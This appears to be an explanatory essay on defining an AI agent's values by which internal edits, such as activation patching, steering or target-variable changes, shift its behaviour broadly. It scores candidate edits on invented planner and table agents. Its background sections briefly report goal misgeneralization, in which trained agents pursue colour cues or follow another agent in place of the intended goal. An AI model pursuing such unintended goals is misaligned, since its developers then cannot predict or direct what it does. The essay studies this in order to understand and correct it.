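# Defining an agent's values by which internal changes shift its behavior broadly

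## Background: choices, inner causes and interventions

An agent's values are, roughly, what it tries to bring about and how it trades those aims off against each other. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, want to apply the word to trained neural networks but disagree about what it should refer to in them. One proposal, the interventionist definition, is that an agent's values are the internal parts whose modification shifts its behavior in a predictable direction across a class of situations. Competing accounts identify values with the agent's choices, a numerical utility function, or many small computations that particular contexts activate.

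Suppose a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to reward. Every training room contains one red ball, some grey boxes and a basket, and the agent gets a reward when the ball lands in the basket. After training, it fetches the red ball in each of a thousand rooms. Does the agent value red balls?

The agent's record fits that answer, but it fits equally well if the agent goes after red things of any shape, round things of any color, or anything that isn't grey. All of these goals lead to the same movements in the training rooms. In a room with a red cube and a blue ball, however, an agent that seeks red takes the cube, one that seeks roundness takes the ball, and one that avoids grey might take either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a model's behavior consistent with a goal if an observer can view the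 behavior as pursuing that goal, and notes that several goals may be consistent with the same behavior.

Experiments have produced very similar cases. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally took the gem, so color seemed to matter more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test in a smaller maze with a hundred agents that differed only in their random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most again preferred the gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, and the network receives the two channels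 separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that agents which had learned to find the line through the green channel chose the green line, while those which relied on the red channel chose the gem. Neither "yellow" nor "line" accurately describes what such an agent had learned to look for.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a different bias. Their maze agents learned to reach one object out of twelve (three colors, four shapes) and then chose between pairs of objects, some with colors or shapes that no agent had trained on. Shape influenced their choices more than color did. The choices were also consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would take more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit the scores, even though nothing in training required any particular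 ranking of unfamiliar objects.

### Four accounts of what values are

Revealed preference comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without any reference to mental states. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, an agent ranks X at least as high as Y if it picks X from some set that also contains Y. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires these choices to be consistent. If an agent takes a red ball when a blue one is on offer, it must not take the blue ball and leave the red one in another room that has both.

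A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and writers use the phrase for two things that are easy to confuse. In decision theory it is a summary. A function *u* represents an agent's preferences if *u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. For a finite set of options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists just in case the ranking covers every pair and is transitive, meaning that if B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A. These numbers carry only an order. Scores of 1 for blue balls and 2 for red do the same work as 1 and 2,000, and nothing inside the agent need compute either. (To measure how much more the agent prefers red, one needs its choices among gambles.)

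On the other reading, the utility function is a working component of the agent. In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022), the alignment writer tsvibt describes the classic model of this kind, a system that searches for actions whose predicted results score highly according to a "utility function box". Rewriting the box changes what the agent pursues. Suppose one red-ball agent predicts the result of each plan and gives it a point for each red ball in the basket, while another looks up its moves in an enormous table that covers every possible room. They choose the same actions everywhere, so the same utility function summarizes both, but only the planner contains a score that a developer could rewrite.

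Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed as an account of human values, replaces the single score with many influences on decisions, called "shards". Past reinforcement forms shards, and matching contexts activate them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research center CHAI, gives the example of a friend's smile, which rewards a person and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit them. A red-ball agent might have one shard activated by the sight of red and another activated by an empty basket, with no overall goal above them.

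Under the interventionist definition, a part of the red-ball agent belongs to its values if changing that part makes the agent fetch blue balls, or leave balls alone, in rooms of many layouts, including rooms not used to find the part. The part might be a group of numbers in the agent's network. A scoring box would qualify if the agent had one, and a shard might, so people who hold different accounts of values can agree that a part counts as a value but disagree about why.

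Beliefs complicate matters for all of them. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List explain why a man named Franz walks to Starbucks for a cappuccino by citing his preference for coffee and his belief that Starbucks has coffee and his office has none. If Franz were convinced that the café had closed, he would stay in, though he would still like coffee. Similarly, a developer who changes where the red-ball agent perceives the ball to be will change where the agent walks but not what it is after. How much this matters depends partly on an old dispute about what preferences are, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Behaviorists hold that preferences only capture patterns in choice, while mentalists hold that they are states of mind, distinct from the choices they help to explain. Mentalists therefore have to say which inner states are preferences and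 which are beliefs.

### Observing a variable and setting it

A drug trial can illustrate the technical sense of "intervention". Suppose 100 patients have a mild form of a disease and 100 have a severe form. The drug has no effect, so 90 percent of the mild cases and 30 percent of the severe cases recover whether or not they take it. If patients choose for themselves, and 80 of the mild cases but only 20 of the severe cases take the drug, then 78 of the 100 who take it recover, compared with 42 of the 100 who don't. The drug therefore appears to work. If a coin flip decides who takes it instead, each group is, on average, half mild and half severe, and 60 percent of each recovers.

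X = 1 means that a patient takes the drug, and Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. The onlooker has estimated P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the recovery rate among people who happen to take the drug, as 0.78. The trial estimates P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the recovery rate when someone sets X to 1 from outside. That rate is 0.60, the same as under do(X = 0). This notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's models, each variable X has an equation X = f(Pa, U) that determines its value from its direct causes Pa and an error term U, which stands for everything the model omits. An intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the example, how ill patients are then no longer affects whether they take the drug.

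A coin toss doesn't guarantee a clean intervention. If swallowing a pill raises patients' hopes and hope speeds recovery, then handing out the drug affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug, and this is why trials give the other group a dummy pill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions, due to the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, that exclude such cases:

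- the intervention alone fixes the value of X;
- it does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- it does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route;
- it leaves Y's other causes as they were.

In a deterministic system, the causal effect is the difference between the value of Y under do(X = x) and its value under do(X = x′), with background circumstances held fixed. The effect may vary with those circumstances. For example, a change that makes an agent choose blue balls instead of red ones in one room might have no effect in another, so a claim about a whole class of situations needs tests across that class.

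The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a barometer, which falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both the fall and the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. Similarly, a number in the red-ball agent's network might rise before every fetch because the sight of the ball causes the rise and, separately, the movement.

### Reading and changing a neural network

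A neural network computes its output in layers. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed while the network runs. Its activations are the numbers that the layers compute, and they change with the input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of activations for each token at every layer.

Researchers often begin by training a probe, a simple and usually linear model that reads some quantity from activations. Trained on recordings from a few thousand rooms, half of them containing a red ball, a probe might learn to tell from the agent's activations alone whether a red ball is in view. This is an observation, so the barometer problem applies. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes techniques that read a model's internal state, which show what the model represents, from techniques that modify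 that state, which show what the model uses.

Activation replacement, which the technical literature mostly calls activation patching, modifies the state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks. The experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome", but the experimenter overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. The experimenter measures how far the output moves toward "Paris", then repeats the process for other places in the network. In a similar example from Lincroft and colleagues, replacing the activations at a single layer and token changed the answer from Rome to Paris. What the experiment can find depends on the choice of inputs. It locates activations that carry the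 landmark when the source is the Louvre sentence, but would locate those that carry the language if the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum.

Heimersheim and Nanda treat restoring a behavior as a test of whether the copied activations are sufficient for it, and breaking it as a test of whether they are necessary. Suppose a behavior requires two components, A and B, to be active together. Copying A alone into a run that lacks the behavior won't restore it, because B is still missing, but disrupting either one in a run that has the behavior will destroy it. If either component suffices by itself, copying one restores the behavior, and disrupting only one doesn't destroy it. Language models do contain such redundant components. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70 percent of the effect lost when researchers disabled the main one.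 They also warn that the method doesn't support claims about behavior outside the range of inputs tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends trying the replacement on new families of prompts and replacing unrelated states as a control.

In steering, a researcher adds a fixed direction to a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The direction is often the difference between two sets of recorded activations. Turner and collaborators recorded a maze-solving network's activations with cheese in the maze and again without it. When they subtracted the difference during later runs, the network ignored the cheese.

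Fine-tuning is further training on new data or a new objective. It changes the weights, so the effect lasts. Brown and Young took agents that had learned to reach one object and trained copies of them to reach another. Features of the earlier goal still attracted the copies to some extent, even when the new goal did not include them. Because fine-tuning intervenes on the agent's training history, researchers can use it to learn what a given course of training does. It is less suited to showing which internal part is responsible, since it may alter weights throughout the network at once.

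### Predicting and changing what a system does next

Developers face the red-ball problem whenever they deploy a system in conditions its training did not cover. Di Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In an example from Google DeepMind (2022), the designers wanted an agent to visit colored spheres in the correct order, but it learned to follow another agent instead. When the other agent visited the spheres in the wrong order, the first agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative reward accumulating.

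tsvibt separates two things a developer in this position may want. One is a compact description of where the agent is heading, good enough to predict its actions or help it get there. The other is knowledge of how to change the agent so that it heads toward a specific different outcome. A description can be accurate but useless for making that change, as with the agent that runs on a table of moves. What the developer does next also depends on which account of values they choose. Someone who equates values with choices will set up more rooms and record more choices. Someone who believes in an inner utility function will look for the component that does the scoring, and a shard theorist will look for the contexts that activate each influence. An interventionist has to change parts of the network and see how broadly the agent's behavior shifts.

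Forecasting an agent's preferences, without trying to change them, may not require looking inside its network. Brown and Young built a model of how training shapes preferences that tracks just ten numbers per agent, while the agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters. They fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages from their training history alone. A developer who dislikes the forecast can use such a model to choose different training, but it does not show what to adjust inside an agent that has already been trained.

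## The interventionist definition stated precisely

### From describing values to changing them

tsvibt uses the term "specifiable values" for values understood well enough that someone could change them, and lists four questions that an account of them should answer:

- What made the agent end up with these values and not others?
- Under what circumstances will the agent keep them? (It might, for example, rewrite itself.)
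- How could someone modify the values in a specific direction, so that the modified agent has a specific effect on the world?
- How could someone alter the process that produced the agent, so that it ended up with other specific values?

The red-ball agent's behavior in a thousand rooms does not answer any of the four questions, because each is about what would happen if something were different. tsvibt suggests replacing the word "values" in these questions with the directions in which a mind ends up pushing the world, to avoid assuming too much about what values are.

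The third question would be easy to answer if every agent had a component that held its values, but tsvibt warns that there may be no such component. The many inborn influences on human behavior don't fully make up what people call their values. Even the utility function box assumes a settled understanding of which worlds are possible, since the function scores possible worlds. An agent has to gain that understanding somehow, and gaining it might change what the agent values.

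In 2023 a commenter proposed a definition of values under the post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, about the network that Turner and collaborators steered away from cheese. If some parts of an agent allow "scalable control" through modification, the commenter would call those parts "the values". A utility function is the classic example, though the commenter added that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one. The commenter had asked whether one part of the network, which the post described as motivation, might only record where the agent believes the cheese is. Changing such a belief does redirect a simple agent, but the commenter didn't expect belief edits to give scalable control. In the commenter's view, once an agent is smart and makes complicated plans, there is no reliable mapping from the state of its world model to an abstract class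 of behavior, such as putting red balls in a blue basket or petting every cat in the environment.

Suppose a developer tries to get a capable agent that fetches red balls to fetch blue balls by convincing it that they are red. The agent might look more closely, or wonder why the ball it remembers as red has moved, and the developer would need another falsehood each time. Changing the agent's goal would avoid this problem, because the agent would then use its own checking and planning to pursue the new goal.

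One of the researchers replied that they studied the network mainly to understand the structure of learned motivation, rather than to control the network through internal edits. They wanted to use that understanding to design training that produces the intended goals. Someone with that purpose can reasonably use "motivation" for parts that don't allow scalable control.

tsvibt returned to the subject in November 2025, in *Ah Motiva 2*. The essay starts from a practical aim, which is to make a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects depend on the judgment of its human operators. The mind's values should then be "such that we can specify the direction of the mind's ultimate effects". This is a criterion for the mind, but tsvibt also treats it as a criterion for the concept of values, which has to be clear and testable enough to make the sentence useful. People's present concepts come mostly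 from familiarity with human wanting, and tsvibt expects inquiry to revise them. For that reason tsvibt declines to settle on one precise definition and prefers to work with several provisional concepts. (The same essay argues that human values run through the whole mind, which would make them hard to edit in one place.)

### A reconstruction

The proposal therefore has no canonical formula, and any exact version is a reconstruction. One possible reconstruction uses four terms:

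- *L* is a locus, an identifiable internal part or variable of the agent that someone can change while leaving the rest alone.
- *l* is a setting of that locus.
- *S* is a class of situations, together with a rule for drawing examples from it.
- *g*(*l*) is the behavior that the experimenter predicts when *L* has the setting *l*.

The experimenter uses some situations from *S* to find the locus and work out a prediction, writes the prediction down, and then tests it on situations held back for the purpose. If *B* is what the agent does in a held-out situation, then

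reach = P(*B* matches *g*(*l*) | do(*L* = *l*)) − P(*B* matches *g*(*l*)).

The first term is the share of held-out situations in which the agent behaves as predicted with the intervention in place. The second is the share in which it behaves that way without the intervention. If the second term weren't subtracted, an experimenter could get a high reach by changing almost anything in the red-ball agent and predicting that it will walk toward the basket, since it nearly always does. If the agent walks toward the basket in 97 percent of rooms after the change and 96 percent before it, the reach is 0.01. Reach can't exceed 1 minus the second term, and it is negative if the intervention makes the predicted behavior rarer.

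The formula resembles the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's causal effect for systems that involve chance, which is the difference in the expected value of Y between two settings of X. Here the formula compares the edited agent with the unedited one, because a developer usually wants to know what an edit would add.

The prediction *g*(*l*) may be quite abstract. *Ah Motiva 2* discusses people who value parliamentary government. They want a parliament to decide, even on issues nobody has thought of yet, rather than favoring a particular budget or law. No ranking of possible worlds expresses this value naturally. For an agent with such a value, *g*(*l*) would have to describe a procedure the agent follows, since the outcomes would differ from case to case.

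Many changes that have little to do with values would qualify on reach alone, so the reconstruction adds specificity as a second condition. The experimenter lists checks on the agent's competence, beliefs and unrelated behavior. Specificity is the share of these checks that give the same result with and without the intervention. The list should leave out anything the new value ought to change, such as where an agent ends up once it wants blue balls.

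A locus then belongs to an agent's values, relative to *S*, to the extent that its settings have both high reach and high specificity. Neither tsvibt nor the commenter names a threshold, so membership is a matter of degree in this reconstruction.

### Two agents that make the same choices

In this invented example, there are 100 numbered rooms. Each has three alcoves, to the left, straight ahead and to the right, which hold a red ball, a blue ball and a grey box in some order. An agent enters, walks to one alcove and picks up what is there. When a bell rings, it leaves through the door behind it. Two agents both fetch the red ball in all 100 rooms and leave whenever the bell rings, so we can't distinguish them by their choices.

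The first agent is a planner. It has a map, which lists the contents of every alcove in every room, and a variable called target color, whose value is "red". It looks up which alcove holds a ball of the target color and walks there. The map has the blue ball and the grey box swapped in four rooms, but this has never mattered because the planner has never fetched a blue ball. The second agent has only a table that lists one action for each room ("left", "ahead" or "right"). Each agent also has a motor strength, a number that scales all its movements.

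The experimenter looks for edits in rooms 1 to 20 and tests them in the other 80, which include the four rooms where the map is wrong. The first check for specificity is whether the agent still leaves when the bell rings. In the second, the planner must light one of three lamps to show which alcove holds the red ball. The table agent has no map to answer from, so it takes only the bell check.

| Edit | Prediction | Rooms that match, with edit | Rooms that match, without edit | Reach | Leaves at the bell | Locates the red ball |
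|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: target color from red to blue | Fetches the blue ball | 76 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0.95 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Planner: red and blue exchanged in the map entry for room 7 | Fetches the blue ball | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Planner: motor strength to zero | Leaves the red ball where it is | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1.00 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
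| Table agent: stored action for room 7 changed | Fetches the blue ball | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 | no map |

Target color has both reach and specificity. The four misses occur because the planner's map shows the blue ball at the grey box, so the planner walks there. If the experimenter had predicted that the planner would walk to wherever its map shows the blue ball, all 80 rooms would have matched. A reach score therefore depends on both the edit and the prediction.

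The edit to the map entry works only in room 7, because it changes one belief about that room. Setting the motor strength to zero has the highest reach in the table, since an agent that can't move never takes the red ball. But the agent also can't leave at the bell, so this edit lacks specificity.

A different edit to the map shows why the checks need to cover beliefs. If the experimenter swaps the words "red" and "blue" throughout the map and leaves the target color alone, the planner fetches the blue ball in 76 of the 80 rooms and leaves at every bell, exactly as it did with a new target color. The only difference is that it now lights the wrong lamp in every room. It still wants red balls but is mistaken about where they are.

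In the table agent, each stored action affects one room. If the experimenter rewrote all 20 actions for the rooms used in the search, the agent would fetch the blue ball in those rooms but still fetch the red ball in the 80 held-out rooms, so the reach would be zero. To rewrite the other 80 actions as well, the experimenter would have to look up where the blue ball is in each room, which the planner does itself.

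The table agent has parts that it uses in every room, such as its motor strength and the wiring that turns a stored word into a movement. Reversing that wiring makes the agent walk away from the red ball in every room, and the experimenter can predict this. But the agent also uses the wiring to respond to the bell, so after the reversal it would walk further into the room when the bell rings, when it should leave. No part of the table agent has both reach and specificity. Revealed preference ranks the balls the same way for both agents, but under the interventionist definition only the planner values red balls.

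### What counts as changing a value

An intervention that violates Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions can make the reach score wrong. Suppose a developer retrains the planner to fetch blue balls instead of editing target color directly. The training might change target color and also correct the four mistakes in the map. The planner would then fetch the blue ball in all 80 rooms, but four of those successes would come from better beliefs, by a route that bypasses target color. The developer would overstate the reach of target color by 4/80, or 0.05.

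The interventions described so far are "hard", meaning they cut a variable off from whatever used to determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "soft" interventions, studied by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines, which add an outside influence and leave the existing ones in place. For example, researchers might give randomly chosen people money on top of what they already earn. In a neural network, overwriting an activation is a hard intervention, while steering resembles a soft one because it adds a direction to what the network computes from its input. A direction strong enough to change an agent's choice in one room might be too weak in a room where the input favors the other choice more strongly, so the strength of the steering is part of the setting *l*.

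Philosophers disagree about whether an intervention has to be possible in some sense for a causal claim to be true. One could write an equation in which being a kitten or a lizard determines whether an animal is warm-blooded, but many would doubt that switching the variable from "kitten" to "lizard" describes a change any animal could undergo. Similarly, the equation "go to the ball of the target color", with the color fixed at red, correctly gives the table agent's choice in all 100 rooms. But nothing inside the agent takes the value "red" or "blue", so the equation doesn't show what anyone would have to change. The reconstruction therefore requires a locus inside the agent, not just a variable in a description of its behavior.

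The definition applies even if nobody can carry out the edit today. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has criticized interventionist accounts as "operationalist", meaning that they tie the concept of a cause to one way of testing for it. The encyclopedia replies that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, and may be true even if nobody can perform one. Observations can also support such a claim. By the same reasoning, an agent could have values that existing tools cannot edit, though they would be harder to identify.

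### How widely a relationship holds

Woodward calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold under many different background circumstances. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) distinguishes two ways a relationship can gain stability, the first of which it calls breadth. Suppose a certain gene makes people take risks. The claim that it causes bungee-jumping holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and have somewhere to do it. The claim that it causes risk-taking holds in all those circumstances and many others, so it is broader.

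Breadth and reach both depend on how one describes the effect. Suppose the experimenter changes the planner's target color to blue in room 7, sees the planner walk to the right, and predicts that it will go right in other rooms. If the blue ball is on the right in 27 of the held-out rooms and the red ball in 26, the edit has a reach of about 0.01 under this prediction. If the experimenter instead predicts that the planner will fetch the blue ball, the same edit has a reach of 0.95.

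The other way is guidance, in which a claim states a condition that it depends on. High cholesterol causes heart disease only if the cholesterol is low-density. Adding "low-density" to the claim doesn't extend it to new cases, but it shows which cases the claim applies to. An experimenter could similarly restrict *S* to rooms where the planner's map is correct, and the reach of the target color edit would rise from 0.95 to 1. This is useful to know, but the edit works in no more rooms than before, so a reach score for a narrow class of situations shouldn't count as evidence about a wide one.

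Blanchard and colleagues also point out a weakness of probabilistic measures of causal strength, which is that they are averages. Two relationships may be equally strong on average even if one holds throughout a population and the other holds strongly in some parts and not at all in others. Reach has the same weakness. An edit with a reach of 0.5 might work about half the time in every kind of room, or it might work in every room with a carpet and in none without one. We would expect the second pattern if the edit had changed a shard that carpets activate. The average alone would not reveal this pattern, so it is better to report reach for each kind of situation too.

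Reach is an average, so it also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. In a set of rooms where the planner's map misplaced half the blue balls, the target color edit would have a reach of about 0.5, although nothing about target color would be different. *S* therefore has to include a rule for drawing examples. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) similarly shows that an information-theoretic measure of how specific a cause is to its effect is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

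Griffiths and colleagues require a distribution over states of the cause, which here would be the settings of *L*. Testing only a blue target shows little about what the planner would do with a green or yellow one. Woodward sometimes uses "invariance" for how far a relationship holds under different interventions on the cause, and Blanchard and colleagues distinguish this from stability. A developer who wants to turn an agent toward a chosen goal, as in tsvibt's third question, needs a locus with many settings that each have a predictable effect. A locus that can only switch off an existing goal is less useful.

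Some of this literature uses "specificity" in yet another sense. Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* calls a relationship between X and Y maximally specific if X is the only cause of Y and has no other effects. Specificity in the reconstruction is roughly the second requirement, except that it allows the many effects that follow from the new value. Motor strength fails because it affects every movement. Requiring X to be the only cause would rule out target color too, since the planner's choices also depend on its map.

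### Desires without a place of their own

Eronen's main argument concerns whether a desire must be a distinct thing in the brain to cause behavior. It builds on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a way of predicting what someone will do by assuming they will act rationally given their beliefs and desires. If Jim says he is going to get a cup of coffee, Jane can predict that he will walk to the kitchen without knowing anything about his neurons. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way. Critics object that desires then seem to cause nothing, since it is Jim's brain states that move his legs.

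Eronen replies that Jane's understanding of Jim also covers what he would do if things were different. If Jim believed the kitchen had run out of coffee, he would probably go to the cafeteria. Changing his beliefs or desires would change his behavior, which is what an interventionist means by calling them causes. Psychologists carry out interventions of this kind. In one type of experiment, subjects watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, are later told, falsely, that the hat was red, and then report a red hat. This experiment changes a belief, and Eronen's argument that desires are also causes depends on treating desires the same way.

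Interventionism doesn't require a cause to be a discrete physical object. A newspaper's editorial policy can affect how people vote. Climate scientists treat a pattern of air pressure over the North Atlantic as a real influence on the climate, although its relationship to the atmosphere's particles is intractably complex. Eronen argues that a desire might be similar. Many different combinations of brain states could amount to the same desire, and the desire might have a more stable connection to behavior than any one of those brain states does.

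An experimenter is supposed to hold other variables fixed while changing the one of interest, but nobody can change a desire while holding every fact about the brain fixed. Eronen, like Woodward in later work, therefore exempts variables that must change with the desire because they constitute it. The planner needs the same exemption, since changing its target color from red to blue necessarily changes the memory that stores the color.

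Eronen's argument helps the interventionist definition with one difficulty, since it implies that a value could be spread over many parts of an agent and still cause its behavior. But the test for being a cause may be easier to meet than the test for being a locus with reach. One could say that the table agent wants red balls if all 100 of its stored actions lead to the red ball, and wants blue balls if they all lead to the blue one. Switching it from the first set of actions to the second would change its behavior in every room, so an Eronen-style analysis might well treat its desire for red balls as a cause. Eronen acknowledges a similar worry about thermostats and chess-playing computers.

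The reconstruction also requires that someone who has studied 20 rooms be able to make the change and predict the result in the other 80. A distributed value can meet this condition. If thousands of numbers in a network jointly store a target color, and an experimenter finds one rule for adjusting them all that works in new rooms, those numbers together form a locus.

We can find such a rule without understanding every step between the locus and the behavior. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychology explains what people do by specifying how the outcome would have differed if an intervention had changed factors such as their psychological states. On this view, the planner's target color explains why it fetched the red ball if a different target color would have sent it elsewhere. Rescorla prefers this approach to theories that require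 explanations to cite laws or mechanisms. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, considers whether searching for psychological causes has to mean searching for mechanisms.

Siegel and Craver (2023) defend mechanistic explanation in response to Woodward and Rescorla, but they argue against setting the two approaches in opposition. The planner example shows why a developer might want both. Testing the target color edit shows that it usually works. Knowing that the planner looks up the target color in its map explains the four failures and would let the developer predict where others will occur.

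### Changing the world instead of the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also bases a definition on interventions, but its interventions change the consequences of an agent's actions. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

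Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then changes the probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left.

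A further test distinguishes what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, which affect where it ends up. Suppose the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position and lets the mouse learn this. The mouse will then stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure based on such tests correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are things an agent values for their own sake. One assumption is that agents always choose optimally.

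Reach and specificity do not distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means to something else. Suppose some of the alcoves were locked and the planner had a variable that made it collect keys. Switching that variable off would change its behavior predictably in every room with a key, and might leave its map and its response to the bell intact. The variable would then score well on both conditions, even though the planner collects keys only to reach red balls. Someone who wants to reserve "values" for what an agent pursues for its own sake would have to add a test like the one Kenton and colleagues use.

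An experimenter can also distinguish the planner from the table agent by changing the world. If the experimenter swaps the two balls in room 7 and lets both agents see the result, the planner can update its map and go to the red ball's new alcove, while the table agent keeps going to the old alcove. This shows that the planner tracks red balls, but it doesn't show which part of the planner a developer should edit to make it fetch blue ones.

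The two approaches also differ over systems that no longer learn. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which would change only with retraining. The interventionist definition can assign values to a trained network on its own, because an experimenter can still set a locus after learning has stopped. Kenton and colleagues' approach bears more directly on tsvibt's fourth question, about how a different process of creation would have led to different values.

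## Objections to the definition, and replies

### Moods, arousal and obedience

A person in a bad mood turns down invitations, gives curt answers and expects plans to fail. Lifting that mood would change the person's behavior in nearly every situation, in a direction their friends could predict. Most people wouldn't call a mood a value, so the specificity condition has to exclude it.

General arousal, meaning how alert and energetic an agent is, resembles the planner's motor strength. An intervention that makes an animal run faster toward food will probably also make it run faster from danger, and checks on unrelated behavior would show this. Many moods also affect beliefs. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, discusses a proposal that some mood differences between forms of depression result from how people divide up possible outcomes. Suppose a student asks a friend,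 "Did I talk too much in class?" Most people would expect a yes or a no. The student might instead see only "yes, and I do talk too much" and "no, but she's just being nice", so that either answer is bad news. An intervention that changed this habit would also change what the student concludes from the friend's answer, so it would fail a check on beliefs.

However, a mood could change only a person's preferences. If an intervention made someone prefer rest to effort without changing their expectations or skills, it would pass the checks. It also seems fair to say that this person wants rest more than before, even if the change lasts only an afternoon.

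Obedience is a harder case for the definition. Suppose the planner has a compliance switch that makes it walk to whichever alcove a person at the door names. If the person names alcoves at random, then with the switch off the planner will go to the named alcove in about 27 of the 80 held-out rooms, because the red ball happens to be there. With the switch on, it will do so in all 80, so the switch has a reach of about 0.66. The switch doesn't affect the planner's map, and the planner still leaves at the bell unless someone tells it to stay.

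One could accept that the definition counts obedience as a value. *Value systematization*, a post about how an agent's values become more coherent, suggests that we can model a chatbot as balancing values such as obedience, brevity and kindness. Similarly, if we learned that a colleague does whatever anyone asks, we would learn something about what matters to them. I see no good reason to exclude obedience from an agent's values.

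But the switch exposes a weakness in specificity, because the experimenter needs some view of what the value is before they can list the checks. Suppose the person at the door tells the planner to ignore the bell, and it stays. If the new value is obedience, staying is a change the value should produce, so the bell should not be on the list of checks. If the new value is fetching whatever the person names, staying is a side effect and counts against the switch. Writing the list in advance prevents the experimenter from dropping a check after the agent fails it, but two experimenters could still begin with different lists.

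### Values spread across the whole mind

The opposite worry is that the definition is too narrow, because some agents may have values but no part that an experimenter could single out. *Ah Motiva 2* considers whether values are essentially "diasystemic", meaning that a value is made up of aspects of many elements of the mind rather than being a single element. tsvibt leaves open whether this must be true of every mind, but considers it visibly true of human values at present.

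One of the essay's examples is a friendship. People notice a friend walking down the street more readily than they notice a faint acquaintance, and noticing a friend who has been drifting away can revive the friendship. Some activities go better with the friend, so the skills they require also bring the friend to mind. Each of these habits helps maintain the others. tsvibt asks how the friendship would still be there if someone deleted all the "mere models" related to the friend. A feeling of warmth might remain, but it could fade quickly without the old patterns of spending time together.

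The other example is picking blueberries. The circuits that control a person's hands depend on what those hands are like, and the visual system of someone who often picks blueberries learns to draw attention to them. tsvibt argues that to like blueberries one has to know what they are, which requires interacting with them. Hands, or something that plays the same role, are therefore part of what makes it true that the person values blueberries. tsvibt is replying to the objection that hands and eyes merely carry out a preference stored somewhere deeper.

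A defender of the definition can answer that a locus may be a pattern spread over many parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an example in a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm would check each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers looked for groups of neurons that stored these intermediate results and couldn't find any. But when they rotated the space of activations in a layer, describing it by weighted combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, they found variables that behaved as the algorithm predicts. An experimenter can therefore set the result for one pair even though no single neuron stores it.

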